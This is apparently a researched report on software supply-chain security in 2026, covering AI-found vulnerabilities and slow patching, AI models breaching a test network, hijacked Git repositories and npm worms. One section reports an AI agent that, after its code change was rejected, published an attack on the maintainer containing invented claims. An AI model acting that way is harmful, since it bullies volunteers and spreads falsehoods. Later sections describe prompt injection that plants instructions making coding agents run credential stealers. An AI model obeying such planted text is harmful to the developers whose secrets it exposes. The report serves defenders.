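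The true figures are probably somewhat better. Anthropic misses some patches that maintainers release without a public notice, and maintainers have had little time to deal with the newest reports. The share patched also doubled, from 6% to 12%. But maintainers would have had to work more than six times as fast to keep the backlog from growing, and undercounting is unlikely to explain a gap that large.

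The security company VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic's public ledger marks only 217 as fixed, just 15 more than in September. The German site KIberblick's *Glasswing* (2026) checked these claims against Anthropic's own totals and judged VulnCheck's criticism only partly justified. The ledger does seem to lag badly. VulnCheck's Patrick Garrity (2026) noted in September, in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, that Anthropic's dashboard reported 421 patches while the ledger listed 202. By November the dashboard total had risen by 208, while the ledger's had risen by 15. Neither count includes the repairs, invisible to outsiders, that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco make to their own products.

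VulnCheck's larger number still matters. More than 30,000 of the findings had not yet gone to any maintainer, mainly because people have to review them first. Some will turn out to be false alarms or duplicates. Hiring more reviewers would shorten this queue, but maintainers would then receive reports faster and their own backlog would grow.

### Too many reports for volunteers

Companies that repair their own code are keeping up better. In three weeks in May, customers of Anthropic's security product used a publicly available model, Claude Opus 4.7, to patch more than 2,100 vulnerabilities. That is roughly 700 a week, or 30 times the rate at which the flaws Anthropic reported to open-source projects were patched. Anthropic says this is largely because open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

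Suppose Mira, the maintainer of the date-formatting package, has five hours a week for it. If a false report takes half an hour to read and dismiss, ten of them use up all five hours. A real vulnerability in the eleventh report has to wait, and repairing it might take another week or two.

Software maintainers are struggling with both poor bug reports and valid ones they lack time to fix. They were already receiving a flood of poor AI-written reports when Glasswing began, and Dash expects some volunteers to give up. Anthropic's reports are much better than most. By May, reviewers had checked 1,752 of the findings that Mythos Preview rated high or critical, and 91% were real. Yet several maintainers told Anthropic that they were badly overstretched, and some asked it to send reports more slowly because they needed time to write patches.

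Some of these reports also waste effort:

- Of the first five findings that curl received from Mythos, three were false alarms and one was an ordinary bug, according to Garrity. VulnCheck later found that curl had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanning.
- Claude rated 91.5% of a set of vulnerabilities as high or critical, whereas the maintainers gave those grades to only 51.3%. A maintainer who trusted Claude's ratings would often work on the wrong problem first.
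- Maintainers had already patched 18 of the vulnerabilities in the ledger before Anthropic reported them.

Anthropic plans to shorten its disclosure period for high and critical vulnerabilities to 30 days, starting in January 2027, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says It Fixed More Than 18,000 Internal Security Issues* (2026). There is a good case for this, because if one model can find a vulnerability, an attacker's model may find it too. But maintainers who can't meet a 90-day deadline will need more help to meet a 30-day one.

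AI could supply some of that help by writing the patches. Peter Bentley, a computer scientist at University College London, warned in Science Focus' *We could be on the brink of total internet collapse* that AI-written code is often convoluted and that using it for patches will create more vulnerabilities. If one patch in five introduced a new vulnerability, 100 patches would reduce the total by only 80. The experience of Anthropic's customers suggests that AI patching is already useful, but a count of patches doesn't show how many caused new problems. Someone who understands the project still has to decide whether to accept each patch.

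### How long machines stay exposed

A patch protects a machine only after someone installs it. In a simple model, half of the machines that still lack the patch receive it every h days, so the share still exposed after t days is 2^(−t/h). If h is 30, about 98% of machines are still exposed after one day and 25% after 60 days.

The 30 days is only an illustration. A phone that updates itself overnight is much faster, and a machine that a hospital can't easily switch off may be much slower. The choice of h makes an enormous difference:

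| Half of the remaining machines patch every | Exposed after 1 day | Exposed after 7 days | Exposed after 60 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 hours | 25% | under 0.01% | almost none |
| 7 days | 91% | 50% | 0.3% |
| 30 days | 98% | 85% | 25% |

If h is 30, about 35% of machines would still be exposed when the finder published the details 45 days after the patch. Another assumption in the model is that everyone eventually installs the patch, but many everyday devices never get it. If a tenth of machines were never patched, about a third would still be exposed after 60 days, instead of a quarter.

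More patches also mean more unpatched flaws on each machine at any time, even if people install patches as quickly as before. When h is 30, the average wait for a patch is about 43 days (30 divided by the natural logarithm of 2). A machine whose software gets one serious patch a week would be missing about six at any time. If AI increased the number of patches tenfold, it would be missing about 60, each for a publicly known flaw that attackers could use. The number of patches has begun to increase. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reported in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* that maintainers of the Linux kernel, the core of the operating system on most servers and all Android phones, patched more than 1,000 vulnerabilities in October.

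Slow patching can damage trust even after everyone has updated, because a patch fixes a flaw but doesn't remove intruders who have already used it. Suppose attackers had an exploit for a widely used program one day after its patch came out. If half the remaining unpatched machines were updated every 30 days, 98% of machines would have been open to attack for some period. The attackers might have entered only a few, but nearly every owner would have to wonder whether theirs was among them.

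### The hardest simulated network

Fast patching works only against vulnerabilities that somebody has already reported. An attacker who can find a new way into each network doesn't need to wait for an announcement. In November 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute tested whether a model could find its own way into a network without human help.

The AI Security Institute spent five months building a test network called Zero Energy with the security firm SpecterOps. The network imitates the computer systems of a company doing sensitive commercial research, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed its design. According to the institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), it has stronger security than the institute's earlier networks and no deliberately planted way in. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra still broke in on all 12 attempts, and GPT-6 Astra did so in all 11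 of its completed runs.

*GPT-6.2 Astra 'blew through' the UK's hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours and cost $168 in computing, compared with 42.6 hours and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. GPT-6.2 Astra's fastest run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. At the median cost, an attacker could try to break into 1,000 companies for about $168,000, though real companies would catch or block some of the attempts.

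The conditions favoured the models in several ways, as Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) explains. The institute had switched off the safeguards that OpenAI applies to the public version. The network had automatic security controls but no staff watching for intruders, so the result doesn't show whether the models could have stayed hidden. A setup error gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, as if an attacker had already got a foothold, although they had no login details. But the models also had no internet access, which made the test harder, and the network offered fewer ways in than most companies' networks because it was smaller and had no cloud systems or real users.

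Even with those advantages, progress has been fast. In April, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the institute's earlier and much weaker test network, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. In May, early users still said that people had to direct such models and check their work, Axios reported in *Tapping the powers of Mythos-like models still requires human intervention* (2026). Six months later, the two Astra models formed their own theories about the network, ran experiments and built tools, behavior that the institute had not seen in its earlier tests.

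A model that fails the test may still do harm. GPT-5.6 Sol never completed Zero Energy, but it was one of the two models involved in the attack on Hugging Face.

### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

Defenders have advantages in the long run. They can search their code before they release it, and a repair protects against every attacker at once. The NCSC argues in its annual report that defenders will keep the structural advantage because they control their own networks. They can install alarms, change the layout and decide what counts as normal behaviour, while an attacker has to work with the network as it is.

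The number of vulnerabilities in any fixed piece of code is also finite. Mythos Preview found very little in curl after other AI tools had searched it, which is some evidence that careful searching can find nearly all of them. But how much repairs help depends on how many vulnerabilities there were to begin with. Suppose defenders find and repair 200 vulnerabilities in a program while attackers independently find 50. If the program had 250 in total, the repairs would remove about 40 of the attackers' 50. If it had 10,000, they would remove about one. The real overlap is probably larger because both sides tend to find the easy ones first, but better models keep finding harder ones. Programmers are also adding new code, and new vulnerabilities with it, faster than ever.

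In the short run, attackers can move more freely than defenders, as Dave Chismon, a senior NCSC official, argued in September (Alexander Martin, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders*, 2026). A criminal whose AI agent breaks something can try elsewhere, but a hospital whose defensive agent shuts down the wrong system may have to cancel operations. The hospital therefore needs testing, approval and a way to undo mistakes, all of which take time.

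Software makers have issued patches at record rates, but in November officials still saw no matching rise in attacks on vulnerabilities. VulnCheck traced 442 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities to Anthropic and found that attackers had used only two. These findings are good evidence against the most alarming predictions from April, but weaker evidence about next year, because companies have restricted access to the strongest hacking abilities and careful intruders may go unnoticed for months. Richard Horne, the head of the NCSC, warned in the same month of a "real prospect of an unprecedented rise" in incidents soon. After the Zero Energy result, the agency urged organisations to expose fewer systems to the internet and install patches within hours, according to KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* (2026).

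Both sides of this argument could be right, but about different periods. Anthropic expects AI to make software much safer eventually, but warns of new risks in the interim, while discovery is fast and patching is slow. The danger during that period depends largely on when attackers can run a comparable model without safeguards. The AI Security Institute's *Updates on AISI's work* reports that recent open-weight models matched the hacking skills of closed models released four to seven months earlier, compared with a lag of six to ten months through most of 2025. The institute cautions that this doesn't predict whether open-weight models will match closed models' bigger jumps since then.

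If the same gap held for GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI released in mid-November, an open-weight equivalent would arrive between March and June 2027. By then, maintainers working at their recent pace would have patched roughly 440 to 740 of the 4,458 vulnerabilities in Anthropic's November backlog.

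## Compromised source code repositories

Anyone who installs a patch trusts the repository it came from. Most software projects, including those on GitHub, keep their code in Git, a program that records every change. Git is good at showing whether someone has altered old changes, but it can't show whether a new change is malicious.

### A chain of fingerprints

Git stores a project's history as a series of commits, each a saved set of changes. Every commit has a fingerprint, or hash, which Git calculates from the files, the author's name, the date, the message and the fingerprint of the commit before it. Altering an old commit therefore changes its fingerprint and every later one.

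As a simplified example, suppose a single number represents the contents of each commit. The commit's fingerprint is the last two digits of the sum of that number and three times the previous commit's fingerprint.

| Commit | Contents | Original fingerprint | Fingerprint if someone changes the first commit from 12 to 13 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 12 | 12 | 13 |
| 2 | 45 | 3 × 12 + 45 = 81 | 3 × 13 + 45 = 84 |
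| 3 | 7 | 3 × 81 + 7 = 250, so 50 | 3 × 84 + 7 = 259, so 59 |

Someone who had written down only the final 50 would know that the history had changed. But with two digits, it's easy to find another history that also ends in 50. Git's fingerprints usually have 40 characters, and nobody has published a practical way to alter a history without changing its fingerprint.

This protects a project only if somebody has the old fingerprint and compares it with the new one. When a developer with an older copy fetches the latest changes, Git shows that the two histories no longer match. A person downloading the project for the first time sees nothing odd, because the fingerprints in the rewritten history are all consistent with each other.

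Even developers who notice a rewritten history may not worry, because people often rewrite history for innocent reasons, such as combining several messy commits into one. *Altered Histories in Version Control System Repositories*, a study of 111 million public repositories, acknowledges that the practice has legitimate uses but warns that rewriting a public history gives attackers a chance to slip in changes.

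Git's chain of fingerprints doesn't protect against a harmful new commit from someone with valid credentials, because Git adds it to the end and gives it a fingerprint like any other. Git also doesn't check the author's name or the date, so whoever makes the commit can enter any name and date.

### Stolen accounts

A campaign that researchers call PolinRider and link to North Korea exploits both weaknesses. According to *North Korea-Linked PolinRider Poisons Over 7,600 GitHub Repositories to Spread Malware* (The Hacker News, 2026), it often starts when a fake recruiter sends a programmer a test assignment that installs malware when run. The malware looks for the programmer's GitHub credentials and uses them to put hostile code into any repository the programmer can change.

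PolinRider can rewrite commits that a programmer has already made. According to ThreatRoundup's *PolinRider Has Poisoned 7,600 GitHub Repos, and Ethereum Steers It* (2026), the author, message and date stay the same, so the list of changes on GitHub looks familiar. The commits' fingerprints change, but few people check them. By late November, the security company Apiiro had counted 7,609 affected repositories across 2,330 accounts. The attackers had reached 2,040 of these repositories in the 11 days to 6 November, or about 185 a day.

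Most of the accounts belong to individual developers, so the number of repositories overstates the effect on widely used software. The attackers don't need AI for any of this, but writing to programmers, running fake interviews and preparing believable assignments take people a lot of work that AI can do cheaply.

### Build systems and developer tools

Many projects' build systems automatically test each proposed change before a maintainer decides whether to accept it, so malicious code may run even if the change is later rejected. In November 2026, attackers used 4,837 hijacked accounts to send proposals to 61,764 repositories, according to TechRadar's *Thousands of GitHub repositories targeted in widespread attack*. *Check your GitHub repos* (Zorz, 2026) reported that the malicious code ran in at least 1,835 of those repositories, about 3%, and collected the build systems' credentials.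 Such credentials often give access to cloud accounts as well as the repository.

Attackers can also get in through developers' own tools. Most programmers write code in an editor and add extensions, small programs by other people that run with much the same access as the programmer. In May 2026, attackers broke into GitHub itself through an extension. The attack on the TanStack packages a week earlier had compromised the computer of a developer of Nx Console, an extension for Microsoft's editor VS Code, according to ARY News' *GitHub confirms internal breach caused by poisoned VS Code extension* (2026). The attackers then published a hostile version of the extension, and a GitHub employee installed it.

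GitHub detected the intrusion on 18 May. The attackers claimed to have copied about 3,800 of the company's internal repositories, and GitHub's *Investigation update* (2026) calls that number broadly consistent with its findings. Tom's Hardware reported that a group called TeamPCP offered the material for sale for at least $50,000. GitHub found no evidence that the attackers had reached customers' own repositories. Some of its internal repositories contain extracts from customers' support requests, and GitHub promised to notify any customers it found had been affected.

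Stealing source code doesn't change the original, so projects on GitHub were no less trustworthy the next day. The longer-term danger is that the attackers could search the stolen code for vulnerabilities and credentials. GitHub began replacing its most important credentials that same Monday, and on 26 May it announced it was also replacing the key that signs GitHub Enterprise Server, a version of GitHub that companies run on their own machines. GitHub mentioned "the advent of AI technologies" among its reasons for being so careful.

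Customers had to install the matching public key by running a short program from GitHub's website. GitHub posted the program's fingerprint on its blog so that customers could check the program before running it. This is a sensible precaution when GitHub's websites are secure, but if attackers had controlled both the download site and the blog, they could have supplied a malicious program with a matching fingerprint.

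### The patient contributor

An attacker can also earn credentials by doing useful work for a project. The best-known case is xz, a compression tool that most Linux systems include. Lasse Collin maintained it as an unpaid hobby. In 2021, someone using the name Jia Tan began sending useful patches. The next year, accounts that nobody on the project knew complained on its mailing list that Collin was too slow. They pressed for a new maintainer, and Jia Tan became one.

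In February 2024, Jia Tan released a version of xz with a backdoor, a hidden way into computers that use it. On some Linux systems, it would have let anyone with a particular secret key take control of a server through SSH, the usual program for logging in remotely. Andres Freund, an engineer at Microsoft, found the backdoor a month later after noticing that logins took about half a second longer than they should. By then the backdoor had reached mainly test versions of Linux, and few important servers ran it.

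The chain of fingerprints stayed intact. Jia Tan was authorized to make the changes, and had disguised most of the hostile code as test files. The piece that activated it appeared only in the archive of files that Jia Tan published with the release, so even a careful reader of the repository would have seen only part of the attack.

Jia Tan spent more than two years on one project. AI agents already write useful patches in large numbers, so one attacker could use them to build trust in many projects at once and wait to exploit it. The accounts that put pressure on Collin would be even easier to automate.

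### An AI agent that attacked a maintainer

In February 2026, an AI agent publicly pressured Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, a program for drawing charts that people download about 130 million times a month. The agent used an account called MJ Rathbun and ran on OpenClaw, free software that lets people run AI agents on their own computers. It proposed a small speed improvement for a task that the project had labelled as a good first one for new contributors, according to Willison (2026). Shambaugh rejected the change.

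The agent looked up Shambaugh's past work and personal information, then published a post of about 1,100 words that accused him of prejudice, ego and fear of competition. The post presented invented details as fact. Slashdot's *Autonomous AI Agent Apparently Tries to Blackmail Maintainer Who Rejected Its Code* quotes Shambaugh's estimate that about a quarter of commenters sided with the agent. The agent made no threat before it published, so "blackmail" is the wrong word. It later apologised but kept sending changes to other projects.

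The person who ran the agent came forward anonymously and described it as a social experiment. The operator said they had not asked for the post or read it beforehand, and usually sent the agent only a few words at a time, such as "respond how you want". They had given it a written personality that described it as a "scientific programming God" and instructed it not to back down when it was right, but none of their instructions were to attack anyone.

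No outsider can confirm this account. In The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*, Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that the agent acted without direction, a 20% chance that the operator ordered or approved the post, and a 5% chance that a human was posing as an AI. The best evidence that this was an AI agent is its activity on GitHub. An earlier post on The Shamblog reports that it worked at regular intervals, day and night, for 59 hours and published the attack eight hours in. That makes a human impostor unlikely, but it is much weaker evidence about whether the operator directed the agent, because the operator could have sent an instruction at any time. The only records of what the operator told the agent come from the operator and the agent.

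Shambaugh understood what the agent was, had time to publish a reply and didn't accept the change. A tired volunteer facing dozens of such posts might have given in, or quit and left the project to whoever offered to take over.

### Instructions hidden in the code

AI coding agents can be misled more directly. Before they start work, they read a project's files, which often include instructions for agents on how to set up and test the code. An attacker who can add a file to the repository can therefore give instructions to every agent that opens it.

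The Miasma worm compromised Microsoft source code on 5 June 2026. Kurmi (2026), in *Miasma Worm Hits Microsoft Again*, examined a commit to durabletask, a Microsoft project that helps programs manage long-running jobs. The attackers made the commit with a contributor's account they had used in May to publish malicious versions of the project's package. They backdated it to March 2020. Its message described a change to the code, but the commit added five files and changed none of the existing code.

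Opening the repository in Claude Code, Gemini CLI, Cursor or VS Code could start a program that stole the developer's credentials, though downloading it was harmless. For most of these tools, the attackers used settings that run a program automatically. For Cursor, they wrote a note in plain English telling the AI agent that it had to run the program to set up the project. A person checking the project's ordinary source code for mistakes would have missed both the settings and the note.

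The attacker may not need access to the repository. Researchers have shown that a fake bug report can make a coding agent run an attacker's commands, according to The Next Web's *Hackers have stopped breaking in. They’re abusing the things developers already trust*. Coding agents process bug reports in order to fix bugs, and anyone can submit a report to a public project.

Telling an agent to obey only its user helps, but the agent has to remember which instructions came from the user. Many agents summarise long sessions to save space. Pixee's *Weekly Security Briefings* reports a test in which five of nine coding agents, when summarising, recorded a line from a web page as an instruction from the user. Pixee sells security products, so it has an interest in finding such problems, but the result is plausible because AI models are generally vulnerable to prompt injection.

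AI tools that check code for attacks have the same weakness. The Hacker News (2026) reported that in June, attackers hid a message in some malicious packages to interfere with AI scanners. If a company uses one AI agent to write code and another to approve it, a single piece of text could compromise both.

### 73 repositories in 105 seconds

Hours after the hostile commit, GitHub disabled 73 of Microsoft's repositories within 105 seconds. The public evidence doesn't establish the claim in Expert Insights' *Worm Hijacked Dozens of Microsoft’s GitHub Repos to Steal Credentials* (2026) that the worm had compromised all 73. Kurmi's analysis identifies one malicious commit in one repository. Microsoft said that it had removed the repositories while it investigated "potential malicious content", and later that it had restored all of them after review, but it didn't say how many had contained malicious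 content.

The list included sample programs and documentation for Windows drivers, which have little to do with durabletask. This suggests that the shutdown was a broad precaution. OpenSourceMalware's *Miasma Blight Reaches Microsoft* concluded from the speed of the shutdown that an automatic system had carried it out, and called its link to Miasma circumstantial.

One of the 73 repositories contained a tool that other companies' build systems use to install programs on Microsoft's cloud. Those systems fetched the tool from GitHub each time they ran, so they stopped working when the repository became unavailable. More than ten engineers reported the problem in one discussion on Microsoft's website. A Microsoft employee guessed that the repository had broken GitHub's rules, then said twelve minutes later that the cause was "an internal management issue". Customers could see that their builds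 had failed, but they couldn't tell whether they had already run malicious code.

Most of them had specified the tool by a label, "v1", rather than by a fingerprint. The maintainer can move a label from one commit to another, so users get improvements automatically, but anyone who takes over the repository can also move the label to a hostile commit. A build system that specifies a fingerprint will accept only the code that matches it.

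### If GitHub itself were in doubt

Microsoft and GitHub were able to deal with 73 repositories quickly because they still trusted the system that stored them. A flaw that became known on 4 March 2026 could have destroyed that trust. Researchers at the security company Wiz found the flaw with the help of AI. They showed that anyone able to send code to a repository, including one they had just created, could run commands on GitHub's servers. According to SecurityWeek, the affected servers gave access to millions of other people's repositories.

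GitHub fixed its website in less than two hours. GitHub's *Securing the git push pipeline* explains how the company knew that nobody had used the attack before Wiz. The attack forced a server to run code that it never runs in normal use, and the server recorded this each time. GitHub searched the records and found only Wiz's own tests. This is strong evidence because an attacker could not have avoided leaving a record.

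If attackers found a similar flaw first and exploited it without leaving a trace, Mira, the maintainer of the date-formatting package, might see nothing wrong when she logged in. Her password would work and her commits would appear under her name. Some might carry GitHub's "Verified" label, but that wouldn't be independent evidence, because GitHub decides when to show the label and signs changes made through its website with its own key. To check for tampering, she would need something outside GitHub to compare the repository with.

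Git helps a lot here because an ordinary copy of a repository includes its whole history. Mira can search GitHub for the fingerprint of the last commit on her laptop.

- If it is the latest commit there too, the two histories are identical.
- If GitHub has her commit and three newer ones, she has to check only those three.
- If her commit has disappeared, someone has rewritten the history.

Other parts of a project are harder to check:

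| Part of the project | What Mira could compare it with |
|---|---|
| Public code and its history | Other developers' copies, copies on other websites, and archives such as Software Heritage |
| Private code | Copies on the team's own computers and backups |
| Commits newer than any outside copy | The memory of the people who wrote them |
| Programs attached to a release | Downloads that users have kept, or a fresh build from trusted code |
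| Bug reports and discussions | Emails and backups, if anyone kept them |
| Permissions and credentials stored for the build system | Usually only the owners' own records |

The stored credentials are a particular problem because an attacker who had copied them could come back and change the code the next day, even if every line had matched.

Her laptop might not be reliable either. In the PolinRider attacks, the rewriting starts on the developer's computer, so the laptop and GitHub could match because the attackers had changed both. Smith's *Malware Modified Your Git Commits?* advises developers who find such changes to treat both the repository and the computer as compromised, and to stop builds and releases until they know more. Copies can also match because they all contain the same hostile code, as with xz, where everyone who downloaded the repository had the same disguised test files.

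For most companies, pausing releases would make sense long before anyone proved that a particular project was infected. Suppose a day's delay costs a company $10,000 and releasing hostile code would cost it $10 million. If a one-day check could show whether the code was infected, waiting would be worthwhile whenever the chance of infection was above 0.1% (10,000 ÷ 10,000,000). If one repository in 73 were infected and the company did not know which, each would have about a 1.4% chance of being infected, well above the level that justifies waiting.

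The same calculation gives a limit on how long people would wait. At 1.4%, the expected loss from going ahead is about $137,000, and waiting more than two weeks for a check would cost the company more than that. It would then have a financial reason to resume releasing software from repositories that nobody had checked, and its customers would bear some of the risk.

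## Poisoned package registries, from npm to Maven Central

A company that pauses its own releases still has to decide what to do about other people's code. Its build systems fetch most of that code from package registries, often many times a day, without anyone looking at it first.

### How a program picks its packages

The bank that uses Mira's date-formatting package keeps a list of its dependencies. Each line gives a package's name and the versions the bank will accept. In an npm version number such as 2.3.1, the 2 changes when an update might break programs that use the package, the 3 changes when it adds features, and the 1 changes when it only fixes mistakes. By default, npm writes the line so that it accepts 2.3.1 and any later version below 3.0.0.

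A tool called a package manager then works through the list:

1. It asks the registry which versions of Mira's package exist and normally picks the newest one the bank accepts.
2. It reads the list of dependencies inside Mira's package and does the same for each of them.
3. It carries on until no new names turn up.
4. It downloads everything and records the exact versions and their fingerprints in a lock file.

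If the build system follows the lock file, it installs the same versions again, even if newer ones have come out. If the project is new or has no lock file, or if a programmer asks for updates, the build system installs the newest acceptable version, which may have been published only minutes earlier.

The bank's programmers chose Mira's package, but they may never have heard of the packages it needs. *Over 140 Popular Mastra npm Packages Hit by Supply Chain Attack*, by Makari, describes how attackers exploited this on 17 June 2026. In 45 minutes they republished 141 packages belonging to Mastra, a set of tools for building AI agents. Each had one new dependency, an imitation of a popular date package. The malicious code was in the imitation, so somebody who checked only Mastra's own code would have missed it.

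Packages on npm can also include a script that runs during installation, so a machine can be infected before anyone uses the package. Python's registry, PyPI, is much like npm but slightly safer in this respect.

| | npm (JavaScript) | PyPI (Python) |
|---|---|---|
| Who can take an unused name | Anyone, except under a prefix such as @mastra that belongs to one account | Anyone |
| Usual choice of version | Newest in the accepted range, until a lock file fixes it | Newest accepted, unless the project lists exact versions |
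| Code that runs during installation | Install scripts, which npm has traditionally run by default | None in ready-built packages, but packages that arrive as source code can run some |
| Publishing from a build system without a stored password | Since 2025 | Since 2023 |

Other programming languages have the same problem. In August 2026, attackers poisoned arrayref, a small Rust package that other packages, including some for cryptography, depend on. According to a notice on SafeDep's *keyv* page, the hostile code ran at build time, as a computer turned the source code into a program.

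### How a registry worm spreads

The Toronto worm broke into one machine after another. A registry worm doesn't have to break into anything after the start, because people's package managers fetch it:

1. A programmer or a build system installs a poisoned package, and the worm starts.
2. The worm collects the credentials it can find, including any that allow their owner to publish packages.
3. It adds itself to the packages those credentials control and publishes each one as a small update.
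4. Other people's package managers find a newer version in the accepted range and install it.

The poisoned packages still work normally. Unit 42, a research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, found that they install without errors or warnings. Security companies often spot a poisoned package within minutes, but Aikido, one of those companies, points out that this doesn't help anyone who has already installed it, because their credentials have been stolen by then.

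Most people who install packages never publish any, so most infections cause no further infections. The worm's reproduction number depends on the few machines that hold publishing credentials, and some of those credentials give control of a hundred packages or more.

### From Shai-Hulud to Tensorlake

GitHub's *Our plan for a more secure npm supply chain* (2025) dates the company's first warning of Shai-Hulud, the first big registry worm, to 14 September 2025. StepSecurity, a company that protects build systems, initially counted more than 40 poisoned packages, including one with over 2 million weekly downloads.

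The worm returned on 24 November and poisoned 492 packages with a combined 132 million downloads a month, according to CryptoSlate's *Malicious worm compromises crypto domains in supply-chain attack*. npm had announced that it would cancel its oldest kind of publishing credential on 9 December. Eriksen suggests in *Shai Hulud Launches Second Supply-Chain Attack* that the attackers wanted to attack once more before the deadline.

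New versions of the attack kept coming in 2026. In May, attackers published 84 malicious versions of TanStack's packages in six minutes, and within 48 hours the campaign had reached 172 packages on npm and PyPI, VentureBeat reported. On 19 May, npm cancelled every credential that could publish packages without a second login step, according to VPNCentral's *npm resets bypass-2FA tokens after Mini Shai-Hulud supply chain attack*. That broke some projects' automatic releases until their maintainers set them up again.

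Also in May, people claiming to belong to TeamPCP, the group that offered GitHub's internal code for sale, published the worm's source code and invited others to adapt it, according to TechRadar's *New ChainDrop worm poisons over 1,300 npm packages*. Anyone could then run a version of it, and other worms, such as Miasma, soon spread through npm as well. ChainDrop, the largest Shai-Hulud descendant so far, appeared on 4 August.

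The most recent case is much smaller. On 7 October, attackers used a maintainer's name to add malicious files to the repository of Tensorlake, a company that provides cloud services for AI agents. A day later, the project's release system published them to npm, according to The Hacker News' *Tensorlake npm Package Compromised to Deliver Shai-Hulud Credential-Stealing Worm* (2026). Only one version of one package was malicious, and Cross (2026) reports in *Shai-Hulud Worm Steals AI Credentials via Tensorlake npm* that it was available for only a few hours.

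The Tensorlake worm kept checking whether a stolen GitHub credential still worked, and if the owner cancelled it, the worm could delete the owner's files. People usually start by cancelling stolen credentials, but here they had to disconnect the machine and remove the worm first, which gave the thief more time to use the credentials.

Detection has improved unevenly. *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026) reports that in September, Aikido found four new npm releases containing worm code that researchers had already documented. npm's malware scanning had let the code through.

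### What the ChainDrop counts mean

ChainDrop began when attackers took over the GitHub account of the maintainer of keyv, a package that programs use to store and look up data. The attackers released a poisoned keyv 6.0.0 at 09:35 UTC, and poisoned versions of ten of the maintainer's other packages followed within an hour. By 13:20, the worm had poisoned 433 packages belonging to more than a dozen other publishers.

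The best figure for the number of poisoned packages is about 450. Likhith (2026), in *ChainDrop npm Worm*, counts 444 packages and 2,212 versions, since the worm often published several poisoned versions of the same package. Integrity360 gives slightly higher figures, 452 packages and 2,251 versions. TechRadar's headline has over 1,300 packages, but the article reports 868 packages and 1,381 versions. The 868 is probably a double count, because it is exactly twice the 434 packages that Aikido reported for the same 1,381 versions. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *Ongoing npm Supply Chain Attack Affecting Keyv and Related Packages ("Shai-Hulud" Worm)* (2026) also gives a figure of over 1,300, but correctly describes it as package versions.

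Even that number overstates how far the worm spread. Five publisher prefixes account for 363 of the 433 packages it reached by itself. One of the five, belonging to the software company ServiceTitan, accounts for 141, all of which the worm could have reached with one stolen credential.

Several reports say the attack took less than four hours, which is how long the worm was seen publishing. How long people could install the results varied a lot:

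- npm began removing one of the maintainer's packages 28 minutes after its release.
- keyv 6.0.0 was the default version for about 100 minutes.
- Eight of the maintainer's 11 packages still had a poisoned version as their newest at 11:16, according to Snyk's *Inside the keyv npm Compromise* (2026).
- Packages from Picsart and Deliveroo were still offering poisoned versions at 18:10, more than seven and a half hours after the worm reached those companies.

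### How many poisoned installs

Nobody has published a count of how many times people installed a poisoned version, but we can make a rough estimate:

poisoned installs = installs per hour × hours live × share that takes the newest version

The affected packages have about two billion installs a month, according to *ChainDrop Worm Hits 400 npm Packages with Two Billion Monthly Installs* (Muncaster, 2026). That is about 2.8 million an hour. If the poisoned versions were live for three hours and 5% of installs took the newest version, there would have been roughly 420,000 poisoned installs.

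The estimate depends heavily on the assumed 5%. It falls to about 83,000 at 1% and rises to nearly 1.7 million at 20%. The other inputs matter less. Using Elastic Security Labs' figure of 1.3 billion monthly downloads for the maintainer's packages would lower the 5% estimate to about 270,000.

The true share was probably low. Three packages, keyv, flat-cache and file-entry-cache, account for more than 80% of the two billion installs, and many of those installs are of old versions. The poisoned release of keyv was numbered 6.0.0, and the previous standard version was 5.6.0. A project set to accept versions from 5.6.0 up to but not including 6.0.0 would not have installed the poisoned one. ESLint 9, a popular tool for checking JavaScript, requires version 8 of file-entry-cache, so installing it wouldn't have pulled in the poisoned 11.1.6 either. But the attackers made keyv 6.0.0 the default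 for anyone who installed keyv without specifying a version.

The number of installs can also be much higher than the number of victims, because a build system may install the same package hundreds of times a day and some companies switch off install scripts. Unit 42 saw the worm run in 10 separate environments and found 453 public repositories, across five GitHub accounts, that matched the way the worm stored stolen data. Those are minimum figures, since Unit 42 sees mainly its own customers and the worm used GitHub for stolen data only as a fallback. Still, if hundreds of thousands of different programmers had run the worm, it would probably have reached far more than a dozen or so publishers.

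The people who don't know whether they were affected far outnumber the victims. Anyone who installed software on 4 August that used one of these packages had to find out which version they got. This takes minutes if the project has a lock file, but otherwise the programmers may have to search the records of every build that ran that day, if they kept them.

### Valid provenance on hostile packages

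Provenance records should make poisoned packages easier to recognise. On npm, they work best with Trusted Publishing, where a maintainer tells npm which GitHub repository may publish a package. Each time that repository's release system runs, it gets a short-lived credential, so the maintainer no longer needs a long-lived one that somebody could steal.

That would have helped against the attack on Axios in March. The attackers published their versions by hand with a stolen credential, so these lacked the provenance records that Axios releases normally had. In ChainDrop, the attackers instead controlled the maintainer's GitHub account. They added the hostile code to the repository, created a release and let the project's own system publish it. The record for keyv 6.0.0 correctly names the repository, the release procedure and the commit, but the attackers had made that commit themselves. As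 Likhith puts it, provenance "cannot prove the commit was authorized."

The attackers had studied how the project made its releases. Their first commit included a fake test that treated the malicious install script as an intended feature, and they deleted the test 21 minutes later, shortly before the release. The commits' missing digital signatures were one remaining clue, but npm doesn't require commits to be signed.

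Microsoft found that many of the later malicious versions had no matching commit or release in the project's repository, because the worm had changed the packages directly. Comparing a package with its source would have exposed those versions, but not keyv 6.0.0.

Unit 42 also found unused code in the worm that targeted OpenSearch, a widely used search program. If that code had run inside the project's release system, it would have used the system's permission to publish a poisoned package and then created a provenance record for it. The record would have been accurate, because the package would have come from that system.

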